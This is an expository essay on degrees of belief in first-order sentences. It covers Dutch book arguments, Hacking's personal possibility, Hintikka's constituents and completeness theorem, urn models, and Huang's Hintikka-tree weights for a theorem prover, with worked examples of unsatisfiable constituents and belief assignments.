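# Degrees of belief in logical sentences, and when a prover built from them is sound or complete

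## What is it to be partly sure of a logical claim?

For someone who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of π, a belief of about 0.1 that it is a 7 seems sensible, because there are ten digits and no evident reason to favour one. Yet the definition of π determines the digit, and a laptop could compute it in moments. Philosophers and computer scientists call this person's state logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a claim whose truth or falsity already follows from things the person accepts. Mathematicians are often in this state, and their hunches about which conjectures are true help them decide which proofs to attempt. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, proposes a theorem prover that works from beliefs of this kind, expressed as probabilities over an exhaustive list of logical possibilities. How reliable such a prover is depends on what the beliefs are like, and first on what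 a number such as 0.1 can mean when the answer could not have been otherwise.

A degree of belief in a logical claim can be a rate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) holds that a good reasoner with no better information should believe a claim to the degree that similar claims turn out true. The paper's example is "the nth digit of π is a 7", which such a reasoner should believe to a degree of about 10% when n is large and there is no quick way to guess the digit. This 10% is not a chance, as with a die, because the digit could not have been different. Nobody has proved that sevens make up a tenth of π's digits in the long run, although the trillions of digits computed so far fit that rate closely. For a one-off conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to say which claims are similar.

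The other common reading takes the number as a price. A belief of 0.1 means that 10 cents is a fair price, for buyer and seller alike, for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. This reading needs no class of similar claims, but it makes partial belief in logical claims harder to justify, because the classic argument for being certain of every logical truth is about bets.

### Validity, and what a search for proofs can settle

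The logical claims here are sentences of first-order logic. Formulas in this logic combine predicates ("x is less than y") with "not", "or" and "and", and with the quantifiers "for some x" and "for every x", which range over individuals. A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable. Huang's example is (∀x)(∃m) m < x, which means that for every individual x, some individual m, possibly x itself, is less than x.

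Whether this sentence is true depends on the structure, which consists of a domain of individuals and an interpretation that fixes which of them each predicate holds of. The sentence is true among the integers in their usual order but false among the natural numbers, because nothing lies below 0. A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in at least one structure, and valid if it is true in every structure that interprets the language, so this one is satisfiable but not valid. "If b has property F, then something has property F" is valid. A sentence is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Huang also allows a structure with no individuals, which most textbooks exclude. This slightly shrinks the set of valid sentences, because "something either is F or is not F" is false in the empty domain.

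For a prover of logical truths, a falsehood is any sentence that is not valid. A prover that endorses (∀x)(∃m) m < x makes a mistake, even though the sentence is true of the integers.

Questions about what follows from axioms about numbers or sets can also be treated as questions about validity. If a theory has finitely many axioms, a claim C is a theorem of it exactly when the single sentence "if all the axioms, then C" is valid. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of the natural numbers with seven axioms, is strong enough to settle any claim about numbers that a finite computation can check, including the claim about the digit of π. If the digit is a 7, the implication from those axioms to a formal version of "the digit is a 7" is valid; otherwise, the implication to the negation is valid. A doubt about the digit is therefore a doubt about whether one sentence is valid. Some theories, including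 the usual set theory, have infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them, so each theorem still has a valid implication from finitely many axioms. When the axioms neither prove nor refute a claim, neither implication is valid, and a prover should endorse neither.

A prover is sound if it endorses only valid sentences and complete if it endorses every valid sentence. A prover that endorses nothing is trivially sound, and one that endorses everything is trivially complete. The terms also apply to systems of proof rules. The standard rules for first-order logic are both sound and complete, so a sentence can be derived with them exactly when it is valid. It follows that a first-order sentence is consistent (no contradiction can be derived from it) exactly when it is satisfiable.

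We can confirm that a first-order sentence is valid by listing all derivations one after another until one ends in that sentence. If the sentence is valid, the search will finish. If it is not, the search runs forever, and the searcher never learns whether a proof is still to come. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid.

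An agent can be ignorant of a logical fact for two reasons. It may not have done enough computation, as with the digit of π, or there may be no mechanical method for settling such questions, as with validity in general. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) argues that these reasons don't explain all logical ignorance, because computational difficulty is a property of infinite families of questions. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a single question. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. Nobody knows whether that system is sound, and no measure of running time captures this kind of ignorance. The objection is fair for single sentences, but a prover needs one policy for all sentences, so the result of Church and Turing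 still applies to it.

### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt

The natural tool for partial belief is probability, and it fails here almost at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the basic axioms for the probability P(A) of a sentence A as follows:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, that is, a sentence true by the meanings of "not", "or" and "and" alone.
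3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are incompatible.

The axioms give every valid sentence probability 1, although only the second axiom assigns that value directly, and only to tautologies. An agent that satisfies them therefore can't doubt "If b has F, then something has F", which is valid but not a tautology in this sense, because its truth depends on the quantifier. To prove this, let φ be any valid sentence and T any tautology. No structure makes ¬φ true, so T and ¬φ are incompatible, and by the third axiom P(T or ¬φ) = 1 + P(¬φ). But "T or ¬φ" is also a tautology, because T is one, so its probability is 1. Hence P(¬φ) = 0. Since φ and ¬φ are incompatible and "φ or ¬φ" is a tautology, P(φ) = 1.

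The omniscience came from a strong reading of "incompatible". On a weaker reading, two sentences count as incompatible only when truth tables are enough to show it. An agent can then doubt quantified sentences, but must still be certain of every tautology, including those whose truth tables would take longer than a lifetime to fill in.

With the full reading, much the same reasoning shows that P(A) can never exceed P(B) when A entails B. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to π. If the digit is in fact a 7, then, given arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian (an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms and who updates them by Bayes' rule) must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Equivalent sentences must also get equal probabilities, however long it would take to discover that they are equivalent.

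An agent is logically omniscient if it is certain of every valid sentence, and so of every consequence of what it accepts. The usual formal models of belief make every agent omniscient, even without numerical degrees of belief. In these models, an agent believes a sentence when it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and a valid sentence is true in every state. Parikh points out that someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would then already know all the theorems, which he reasonably calls absurd.

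### The Dutch book argument and Hacking's reply

One might answer that the axioms describe how beliefs should be, and that people fall short of them. The best-known argument for this goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose the agent money however things turn out. Suppose φ is valid and an agent believes it only to degree 0.9. The agent should then be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. Since φ is valid, the agent always has to pay out the $1, and loses 10 cents. In general, the agent loses 1 − P(φ) dollars on such a ticket, which is zero only if the agent is certain of φ.

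The person with a belief of 0.1 that the digit of π is a 7 can be made to lose money in the same way. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker buys the ticket from them for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is not, the bookmaker sells them the ticket for 10 cents and pays nothing. One of these trades is a guaranteed loss for the person, and anyone who has computed the digit knows which one.

Much depends on the premise that the agent can be held to such bets. It must trade in either direction at a price equal to its belief, on claims whose outcome logic already settles, against an opponent who may know that outcome. But an agent can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and an opponent could just as well pick the side on which the agent is sure to win. A bet on the validity of φ may also never be settled, because if φ is not valid, the search for a proof may never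 end.

The encyclopedia also discusses what "sure" means in "sure loss". If a sure loss is one that the agent could foresee, an agent who cannot tell that φ is valid does not face one. If it is one that some mechanical procedure could always identify, the argument fails for logical truths in general, because no procedure decides which sentences are logical truths. The argument works only if a sure loss is one that occurs in every logically possible case, whether or not anyone could notice it.

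Ellery Eells, whom Garrabrant and colleagues cite, complained that on this standard a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. This resembles ordinary inside information. A bookmaker who has already seen a coin land heads can also take money from someone who offers even odds, and nobody concludes that the victim should have been certain of heads. A defender of the argument will reply that the coin could have landed tails, whereas the digit could not have been different. That is true, so the remaining dispute is about which possibilities count when we call a loss sure.

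The standard also ranks beliefs oddly. Suppose an agent must post a price for a bet that the digit is 7. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss against an informed opponent, but a price of exactly 1 avoids a loss if the digit is 7. The test of sure loss could therefore rank a guess of 1 above a price of 0.1, even though only 0.1 reflects the agent's evidence.

The philosopher Ian Hacking answered the argument in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking 2012), which opens with a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory in full, this person would have to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking replies that a real person's probabilities should be judged against what that person knows to be valid. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops the idea.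 A world is personally possible for someone if their observations and reasoning so far have not ruled it out. A loss shows that a person is irrational only if it occurs in every world that is still personally possible for them. Some of these worlds may be logically impossible. For example, a person who has not seen Euclid's proof may leave open a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes.

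Pettigrew's example is a student who has just learned truth tables and has to assess Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The law is a tautology, so the ordinary axioms require the student to be certain of it from the start. Yet the student is surely not irrational to start with some doubt and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. On Hacking's account, the student does not have to be certain until the table is complete, because only then has the student ruled out every world in which the law fails.

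This view could seem to excuse laziness, since a person who never thinks rules nothing out and so can hardly be called irrational. Pettigrew answers with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that information never lowers the expected value of a decision one has yet to make, provided it takes no effort or resources to get. Someone who could easily settle a logical question, and who has a stake in the answer, can therefore be criticized for not doing so. An ideal agent with unlimited computation and memory can do all such reasoning without effort, so Pettigrew still requires it to be logically omniscient. The Dutch book argument thus seems to have real force for such an agent, and much less for anyone else.

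Hacking's reply does not determine which degree of belief to hold. It permits a belief of 0.1 about the digit before anyone computes it, but by itself it also permits 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of all proposals that relax the axioms until somebody finds a proof.

No program can compute, as exact fractions, probabilities that equal 1 for every valid sentence and are less than 1 for all others. Such a program would decide validity by checking whether P(φ) equals 1, and Church and Turing proved that no program can decide validity. The task becomes easy, but useless, if sentences that are not valid may also get probability 1. For example, let P(φ) be 1 if φ is true in one particular structure with a single individual, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this for any sentence, the axioms of probability hold, and every valid sentence gets probability 1. But an agent with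 these probabilities is also certain that if anything is F then everything is F, which is false when one individual is F and another is not.

Huang sees the difficulty as circular. The beliefs are meant to help a prover find proofs, so the agent must have them before the proofs exist. But if equivalent sentences must receive equal probabilities, the agent has to know which sentences are equivalent before it can assign any, and it would already need a prover to know that in general. An agent that already knew every theorem would have nothing left to learn. A usable assignment must therefore allow different degrees of belief in sentences that are in fact equivalent, and it must rest on a list of possibilities that someone can write down without first checking which of them are consistent.

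## How can all the possible kinds of world be listed without a prover?

If the individuals are few and have names, the list is easy to write. With three individuals and the single predicate <, there are nine ordered pairs for which < either holds or doesn't, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible worlds. "For every x" is then shorthand for an "and" with three parts, and "for some m" for an "or" with three parts. But a valid sentence must be true in domains of every size, and over an infinite domain this translation is infinitely long. Over the integers, Huang's example, (∀x)(∃m) m < x, becomes an infinite "and" of infinite "or"s.

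Leaving out infinite domains would give wrong answers. For example, the integers satisfy the claim that something exists, nothing is less than itself, < is transitive, and everything has something less than it. No finite domain satisfies this claim, because repeatedly moving to a smaller individual would eventually lead back to an earlier one, which by transitivity would be less than itself. A list of only finite worlds would therefore make the claim's negation look valid when it isn't.

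### Kinds of individual

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka solved the problem in *Distributive Normal Forms in First-Order Logic* (1965) by listing kinds of individual instead of individuals. He then described a world by which kinds have members, regardless of how many members each kind has.

The idea is simplest when each predicate applies to one individual at a time. Georg Henrik von Wright introduced such normal forms for this case, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hintikka, Jaakko (1929–)*. With the predicates "red" and "round", there are four kinds of individual. Each kind either has members or does not, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of world, all of them possible.

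A predicate like < makes this harder because it relates individuals to each other. x's kind now depends on which other individuals exist and how they relate to x, and their kinds depend on still others. Hintikka stops this regress by fixing the number of nested quantifiers, called the depth.

His building block is the attributive constituent, which describes one individual relative to those already under discussion. At depth 0 it consists of a yes or no to every question that the predicates pose about the new individual, alone or together with the earlier ones. At depth d it consists of those same answers plus, for every attributive constituent of depth d − 1 about one further individual, a yes or no to whether such an individual exists. In symbols, with ± marking a choice between a formula and its negation:

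γ^(d)(x₁, …, x_k) = γ^(0)(x₁, …, x_k) ∧ ⋀ ± (∃y) γ^(d−1)(x₁, …, x_k, y)

The large ∧ runs over all the attributive constituents of depth d − 1. A constituent of depth d consists of the outermost layer alone. For every attributive constituent γ^(d−1)(x) about a single individual x, it contains either (∃x) γ^(d−1)(x) or its negation. So a constituent states which kinds of individual exist and which don't, down to a given level of detail. *A note on distributive normal forms* (Scott, 1979) recasts constituents as nested sets, which is convenient because the set of kinds that exist determines the constituent.

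The inventory is finite if the language has finitely many predicates and no function symbols. Such a language can still express names and functions by using predicates. The predicate "x is c" can replace a name c, and in a logic with equality the three-place predicate "x + y = z" can replace addition.

### Counting the constituents of one predicate

One example is a language whose only predicate is <, without equality, and with the empty domain allowed. The predicate < need not be an ordering, so an individual may be less than itself.

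At depth 0 there is one constituent, the sentence ⊤ that is true in every structure, because a sentence without quantifiers cannot mention any individual in this language. At depth 1, the only question about an individual x is whether x < x. That makes two kinds of individual and 2^2 = 4 constituents:

- Nothing exists.
- Something exists, and everything is less than itself.
- Something exists, and nothing is less than itself.
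- Some individuals are less than themselves and some are not.

At depth 2 a kind of individual includes facts about a second individual y. Three questions place y relative to x: is x < y, is y < x, and is y < y? They have eight possible sets of answers. To give the kind of x, we state whether x < x (two options) and then, for each of the eight descriptions, whether some y fits it (2^8 = 256 options). This makes 2 × 2^8 = 512 kinds of individual. Any set of these kinds may be the set that has members, so there are 2^512 constituents, a number with 155 digits. (The formula displayed in Huang's paper numbers the choices up to 2^512, a misprint for 512.)

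Familiar structures have short inventories. Among the integers, no x is less than itself, and each x has something above it and something below it. The only other description that any y fits is the one with three negative answers, which x itself fits. So all integers are of one kind at depth 2. The natural numbers come in two kinds, because 0 has nothing below it. The rational numbers have the same depth-2 constituent as the integers. The two structures first differ at depth 3, because there is always another rational between two different rationals, but there is no integer between 4 and 5.

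Huang (2020), in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, gives a recursion for the counts in logic with equality, and it has the same form here. Let K(d, k) be the number of attributive constituents of depth d that describe the last of k individuals. With one two-place predicate, 2k − 1 questions involve the last individual, so

K(0, k) = 2^(2k−1)

K(d, k) = 2^(2k−1) × 2^K(d−1, k+1)

and the number of constituents of depth d ≥ 1 is 2^K(d−1, 1). For depth 2 this gives K(1, 1) = 2 × 2^8 = 512, as above. For depth 3, K(1, 2) = 8 × 2^32 = 2^35, and so K(2, 1) = 2 × 2^(2^35). The number of kinds of individual alone now has about ten billion digits, and the number of constituents is 2 raised to that number. Each further level of depth adds another storey to the tower of exponents. Huang accordingly presents the theory as a thought experiment, although an agent that declines to distinguish some kinds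 can work with a shorter list.

### From sentences to normal forms

Any structure has a definite set of kinds with members, so exactly one constituent of each depth is true in it. Two different constituents of the same depth can't both be true, because at least one kind has members according to one constituent but not the other.

It follows that any sentence can be rewritten as a disjunction of constituents of its own depth, which is Hintikka's distributive normal form. The rewriting is mechanical and works from the inside of the sentence outwards:

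1. Replace "for every x" by "there is no x such that not".
2. Replace an atomic formula such as m < x by the list of all descriptions of x and m that include it.
3. For "or", merge the two lists. For "not", take every description of that depth that is missing from the list.
4. For "there is an m such that", move one level up and keep each description in which at least one of the listed kinds of m exists.

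No step asks whether a description is satisfiable, which is why the procedure needs no prover.

Of the eight descriptions of a second individual, four place it below the first, x. An x with nothing below it lacks all four, and there are 2 × 2^4 = 32 kinds like that. The sentence (∀x)(∃m) m < x is true when none of these 32 kinds has members, so its normal form consists of the 2^480 constituents in which only the other 480 kinds can have members. These include the constituent of the integers and that of the empty world, where the sentence is true because there is no x to violate it. The constituent of the natural numbers is not among them, because no natural number is below 0.

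A sentence can have more than one normal form, because adding or deleting an unsatisfiable constituent doesn't change when the disjunction is true. The procedure above yields one particular form for a given sentence, but the forms it yields for two equivalent sentences may differ in their unsatisfiable constituents.

A sentence is valid exactly when its normal form contains every satisfiable constituent of its depth, which in principle gives a simple test for validity. If a satisfiable constituent is missing, it is true in some structure. Every other constituent of the same depth is false in that structure, so the sentence is false there too. If none is missing, the normal form contains the one constituent that is true in any given structure, because that constituent is satisfiable. The sentence is therefore true in every structure.

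We can write down all the constituents and all the normal forms, but no algorithm can tell, at every depth, which constituents are satisfiable. Such an algorithm would decide validity, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

### Refinement

If we delete the deepest layer of quantifiers from a constituent of depth d + 1 and remove repetitions, a constituent of depth d remains. We call the deeper constituent a refinement of the shallower one, and a refinement of a refinement is also a refinement. Every constituent is equivalent to the disjunction of its refinements at any greater depth. The integers and the rationals, for instance, satisfy different depth-3 refinements of the same depth-2 constituent.

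Counting confirms that every constituent of depth 2 in the example refines exactly one constituent of depth 1. Of the 512 kinds at depth 2, half have x < x and half do not. "Nothing exists" has one refinement, which again lists no kinds. "Something exists, and nothing is less than itself" has 2^256 − 1 refinements, one for each non-empty set of the 256 kinds without x < x. The constituent in which something exists and everything is less than itself also has 2^256 − 1, and the one in which some things are less than themselves and others are not has (2^256 − 1)^2. These numbers add up to 2^512, the total number of constituents of depth 2.

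The refinements therefore form a tree with ⊤ at its root, and an agent can spread weights over it. Huang defines refinement more loosely, so that one constituent may refine two others of equal depth. Huang then proves that any such shared refinement is unsatisfiable, because a structure that made it true would also make both of its parents true, and the parents are mutually exclusive. Removing one of the two links restores the tree without changing whether either parent is satisfiable.

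### Trivial inconsistency

Many unsatisfiable constituents can be detected by a fixed mechanical test. Hintikka's test has two parts, and he called a constituent that fails it trivially inconsistent.

The y in "there is a y" may be x itself. A kind of individual x is therefore impossible if x < x but no y satisfies all of x < y, y < x and y < y, because x itself is such a y. Of the 512 kinds at depth 2, exactly half are impossible for this reason or for the matching reason when x is not less than itself. A satisfiable constituent can list only the other 256 kinds, so at most 2^256 of the 2^512 constituents, or one in 2^256, are satisfiable. Nelte (1997), in *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form*, likewise found that the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent.

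The other part of the test compares the layers. Any individual that appears as y in the description of some x must also have a place in the main inventory. For example, the layers clash if every kind in the inventory has "x is not less than itself" but one of them includes the existence of a y with y < y. To find such clashes mechanically, we delete one layer of quantifiers at a time and check that the same shallower constituent remains whichever layer we delete.

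But some impossible constituents of depth 2 pass both parts. Among the natural numbers, 0 is not less than itself, has something above it, and has nothing below it. Let U be the constituent in which every individual is of this kind. U is unsatisfiable, because if y is above x, then x is below y, so y is not of this kind. Yet U passes both parts, because each x has a match for itself among its ys, and both layers contain only individuals that are not less than themselves.

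The contradiction appears at depth 3. A refinement of U must describe which third individuals z exist for an x and a y above it. One such z is x itself, which is below y. Deleting x from the description leaves an individual y with something below it, but U contains no such kind. Every depth-3 refinement of U fails the test in some way.

We could add a check that swaps x and y, and U would then fail at depth 2. But no mechanical test can detect every unsatisfiable constituent at its own depth, because such a test would decide validity, which is undecidable.

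### Hintikka's completeness theorem

Hintikka's completeness theorem states that a constituent is unsatisfiable exactly when all of its refinements at some depth are trivially inconsistent. U is an example of such a constituent.

One direction is immediate, because a constituent is equivalent to the disjunction of its refinements at that depth. If all of those refinements are unsatisfiable, so is the constituent.

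Conversely, suppose a constituent has, at every greater depth, at least one refinement that passes the test. Deleting the deepest layer of a constituent that passes leaves one that also passes, so the passing refinements form an infinite tree. Each node has only finitely many children, so by Kőnig's lemma the tree contains an infinite path. (The root has infinitely many descendants, so at least one of its finitely many children must too, and repeating the argument from that child builds the path.) The path describes a single world in ever finer detail.

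To build that world, we introduce a named individual for every "there exists" along the path and use the descriptions to determine how the named individuals relate. Because the path never fails the test, these descriptions never contradict each other. The original constituent is true in the resulting structure, so it is satisfiable.

This last step needs a test of the right strength. Nelte found an error in Hintikka's attempted proof, and proved a similar theorem for a test with a stronger condition. Roughly, an attributive constituent about y records how y relates to x, but not whether x is less than itself. Checking that description alone can miss a contradiction with what the earlier layers settled, so the stronger condition takes those layers into account. Hintikka's theorem may still be true for his own test. Huang, citing Nelte, warns that some versions of the test are too weak, but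 needs only one adequate test, which Nelte's result supplies.

The theorem gives a way to search for proofs. To show that a sentence is valid, we write its negation in normal form, remove the trivially inconsistent constituents, replace the rest with their refinements one level deeper, and repeat. If the sentence is valid, the search eventually reaches a depth where no constituents remain. Otherwise it never ends, like the search through derivations.

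We also can't compute in advance how deep to look. Suppose a program could compute, for any constituent, a depth by which any inconsistency must show. We could then expand the constituent to that depth and test each refinement, and the constituent would be satisfiable exactly when at least one refinement passed. This would give us an algorithm for deciding validity, and no such algorithm exists. Each unsatisfiable constituent has a definite depth at which its inconsistency shows (3 for U, with the two-part test), but no algorithm can compute a bound on that depth for every constituent.

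### Impossible possible worlds

Until someone looks at depth 3, U is on the list alongside the constituents of the integers and the natural numbers. Hintikka regarded constituents like U as "impossible possible worlds", which an agent treats as possible even though further reasoning will rule them out. They closely resemble the personally possible worlds in Pettigrew's account of logical ignorance, but Hintikka's come from an explicit construction.

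The sentence "if some individual has something above it, then some individual has something below it" is valid and simple. But the normal form that the earlier procedure computes for it does not contain U, because in U the first half of the sentence is true and the second half is false. An agent that has not ruled out U can therefore doubt the sentence without contradicting anything it has checked at depth 2.

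Veikko Rantala's urn models, introduced in 1975, answer the objection that U describes nothing and is a world only in a manner of speaking. Each quantifier can be thought of as drawing a ball from an urn. The urn holds the same balls at every draw in an ordinary structure, but in an urn model the available balls may depend on which ones were drawn earlier, so the domain can change as a sentence is evaluated.

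U is true in an urn model with two individuals, a and b, where a < b and no other relation holds between them. The urn holds only a at the first draw, and b is added before the second. The first individual drawn must therefore be a, which has b above it, has nothing below it, and is not less than itself. So every individual that can be drawn first is like 0, as U requires. U would be false if b could also be drawn first, because b has a below it.

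Some urn models are not plausible pictures of ignorance. For example, if somebody empties the urn after the first draw, an x exists but no y does, and even a careless reasoner should object. Hintikka, in *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), therefore accepted only urn models whose changes go undetected within the number of draws that the depth allows. These models correspond to the constituents that are not trivially inconsistent.

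On this picture, the agent loses track of individuals between one quantifier and the next. The picture fits many proofs. Each extra level of depth brings in one more individual, much as a proof in geometry may need an extra line. Huang gives a similar explanation of why looking deeper can expose an impossibility.

Constituents do not suit every kind of logical ignorance. In an urn model, "not", "or" and "and" work as usual, and in the rewriting procedure "not" and "or" act on lists of constituents as truth tables require, so the normal form of a tautology contains every constituent of its depth. Constituents therefore cannot represent the doubts of Pettigrew's student, who has not yet filled in the truth table for Peirce's law.

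## How are degrees of belief assigned to sentences?

The constituents form a tree with ⊤ at its root, so an agent can express its beliefs by dividing a weight of 1 among the branches. Huang calls the result a Hintikka tree. It gives every constituent δ a weight H(δ) between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

1. H(⊤) = 1.
2. H(δ) = Σ H(δ′), where δ′ runs over the refinements of δ one level deeper.

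Hintikka had described such weights in prose in 1970, as part of his work on inductive reasoning, and Huang turned the description into definitions.

The weights at each depth add up to 1, because the only constituent at depth 0, ⊤, has weight 1, and the weight of each constituent is divided among its refinements at the next depth. A constituent with positive weight therefore has at least one refinement with positive weight, so the tree contains at least one infinite path of constituents with positive weight. The weight of a constituent need not match the share of structures in which it is true. An agent whose weights did match these shares would give 0 to every unsatisfiable constituent, which would require knowing which constituents are unsatisfiable.

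The second condition is why Huang has to remove a link wherever an unsatisfiable constituent refines two others. Otherwise, its weight would count towards both parents. If that weight were 0.1 and the parents' level added up to 1, the level below would add up to only 0.9. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* gives a rule for choosing which link to keep. A constituent goes under the one that remains when we delete its deepest layer of quantifiers. If there is no such constituent, it goes under any constituent it refines, and if it refines none, under any constituent of the right depth. With repetitions removed, the first case always applies, so the arbitrary choices never arise. Arbitrary choices would change some beliefs, because the chosen parent's weight has to include the child's, but they affect only unsatisfiable constituents, so they cannot change which sentences are valid.

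The agent's belief in a sentence φ is the total weight of the constituents in its normal form:

B(φ) = Σ H(δ), where δ runs over the normal form of φ.

The normal form here is the list of constituents that the mechanical rewriting procedure produces, including any unsatisfiable ones. To combine sentences of different depths, we first replace the constituents of the shallower sentence with their refinements. This does not change the belief in that sentence, because of the second condition.

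### An example with four constituents

Suppose that at some depth only four constituents, A, B, C and D, are not trivially inconsistent, and that the agent gives all its weight to them.

| Constituent | Weight | Satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | no |
| C | 0.2 | no |
| D | 0.1 | yes |

The agent does not know what is in the last column. Like U, the constituent in which every individual has something above it and nothing below it, B and C have contradictions that appear only at a greater depth. The example is artificial because real lists are vastly longer.

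The sentence "A or B or D" is valid because it includes both satisfiable constituents, A and D. Yet the agent's belief in it is only 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The agent assigns the remaining 0.2 to C, an unsatisfiable constituent that it has not ruled out. "A or D" is also valid, but the agent believes it only to degree 0.5.

The agent is surer of "A or B", at 0.7, than of "A or D", although "A or B" is not valid. "A or B" also entails "A or D", because B is never true, so any structure that makes "A or B" true makes A true. An agent that obeyed the ordinary axioms of probability could not be surer of a sentence than of its consequence.

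A bookmaker who knows that C is unsatisfiable can exploit this by paying the agent 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if "A or B or D" is true. The bookmaker is certain to gain 20 cents. As far as the agent can tell, though, C might be true, and then the agent would keep the 80 cents. More generally, no finite set of bets at the agent's prices makes the agent lose in every constituent that has positive weight, because its gains and losses, averaged over the constituents by their weights, cancel out. The agent therefore fails the classical Dutch book test but passes Hacking's version, which counts only worlds the agent has not yet ruled out.

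### Equivalent sentences with different beliefs

Huang proves that equivalent sentences can receive different beliefs by using a uniform tree, in which all constituents of the same depth have equal weight. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be different unsatisfiable constituents of the same depth, and let N be the number of constituents at that depth. The sentences δ₁ and δ₁ ∧ δ₂ are equivalent because neither is true in any structure. The normal form of δ₁ is δ₁ itself, so the belief in it is 1/N. The normal form of δ₁ ∧ δ₂ contains only the constituents that appear in the normal forms of both δ₁ and δ₂. There are none, so the belief in δ₁ ∧ δ₂ is 0.

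This proof has a gap, because equal weights at every depth can violate the second condition on a Hintikka tree. In the language with the single predicate <, each of the four constituents of depth 1 would have weight 1/4. But "Nothing exists" has only one refinement, and that refinement would have weight 1/2^512 instead of 1/4. We could fix this by moving unsatisfiable constituents from parent to parent until every parent had the same number of children. It is simpler to divide each constituent's weight equally among its refinements.

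Huang's conclusion still holds after this change, because the argument requires only one unsatisfiable constituent with positive weight, and U is one. U refines "Something exists, and nothing is less than itself", which has weight 1/4 and 2^256 − 1 refinements. When this weight is divided equally among the refinements, the agent believes U to a degree of about 2^−258 but believes the equivalent sentence "U and not U" to degree 0.

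A more natural pair of equivalent sentences is (∃x)(∃y) x < y and (∃x)(∃y) y < x. They differ only in which of the two individuals comes first, but in U the first sentence is true and the second is false. Suppose an agent gives U a weight of 0.3, and the two sentences have the same truth value in every other constituent with positive weight. Then the agent's degree of belief in the first sentence is 0.3 higher than in the second.

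Without any evidence, two ways of spreading weight evenly can give very different degrees of belief in the same sentence, so neither is a neutral starting point. The normal form of (∀x)(∃m) m < x contains 2^480 of the 2^512 constituents of depth 2. If the agent gives all 2^512 constituents equal weight, its belief in the sentence is 2^−32, or about one in four billion. If it instead divides each constituent's weight equally among its refinements, its belief is about 0.250008, nearly all of it from the empty world.

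### What the number measures

Each constituent at the depth of φ belongs to the normal form of either φ or ¬φ, but not both, so B(φ) and B(¬φ) always add up to 1. This does not quite fit Huang's description of B(φ) as the agent's belief in the validity of φ. For example, neither (∀x)(∃m) m < x nor its negation is valid, so someone who knows this should believe in the validity of each to degree 0.

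It makes more sense to read B(φ) as the agent's belief that φ is true in a particular structure that it has not fully identified. B(φ) then reflects the agent's uncertainty about both which constituents are satisfiable and which of the satisfiable ones is true in the structure. In Hintikka's inductive setting, the structure is the actual world, so observation could reduce the second uncertainty. In pure logic, there is no particular structure to observe. As a result, we can infer little about validity from an intermediate degree of belief. In the example, the agent believes the valid sentence "A or D" and the unsatisfiable sentence "B or C" to the same degree, 0.5.

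We can represent a belief of 0.1 that a remote digit of π is a 7 as a conditional belief, given the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose the constituents in which the axioms hold have a total weight of 0.5, and those in which the digit is also a 7 have a total weight of 0.05. The conditional belief is then 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. But the belief in the sentence "if the axioms hold, the digit is a 7" is 0.55, because an implication is also true wherever the axioms fail. Huang likewise notes that the probability of an implication differs from the corresponding conditional probability. Both reach 1 exactly when no weight remains on constituents in which the axioms hold and the digit is something else. A prover that requires certainty can therefore use the implication, but an agent pricing a bet on the digit should use the conditional belief.

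### Constraints that remain

The agent can't assign beliefs to sentences arbitrarily, because each belief is a total over a set of constituents. Huang lists several consequences:

- B(¬φ) = 1 − B(φ).
- B(φ and ψ) is never greater than B(φ) or B(ψ).
- B(φ or ψ) is never less than B(φ) or B(ψ).

The belief in a disjunction also equals B(φ) + B(ψ) − B(φ and ψ). In the example, "A or B" has belief 0.7 and "B or D" has belief 0.4. Their conjunction is B, with belief 0.3, so their disjunction, "A or B or D", has belief 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.8. The agent therefore still obeys the rule for adding probabilities, provided that two sentences count as incompatible only when their normal forms have no constituent in common. This weaker reading of "incompatible" leaves room for logical doubt.

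For quantified sentences, the constraints concern kinds of world. An agent that gives weight 0.2 to the constituent of the natural numbers cannot believe (∀x)(∃m) m < x to a degree above 0.8, because 0 is a counterexample in that constituent. Huang contrasts this with logician Haim Gaifman's condition, which ties the probability of a universal claim to the probabilities of its instances, one individual after another. A Hintikka tree needs no names for individuals, so it can treat a universal claim over an infinite domain like any other sentence.

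### Certain of every tautology

According to Solaki's *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic*, a realistic model of reasoning should describe agents who are logically competent but not omniscient. An agent with a Hintikka tree need not be omniscient, but it is far more competent than any person. It is certain of every tautology, whatever the weights on its tree, because a tautology's normal form contains every constituent of its depth. It also gives the same degree of belief to any two sentences that truth tables show to be equivalent.

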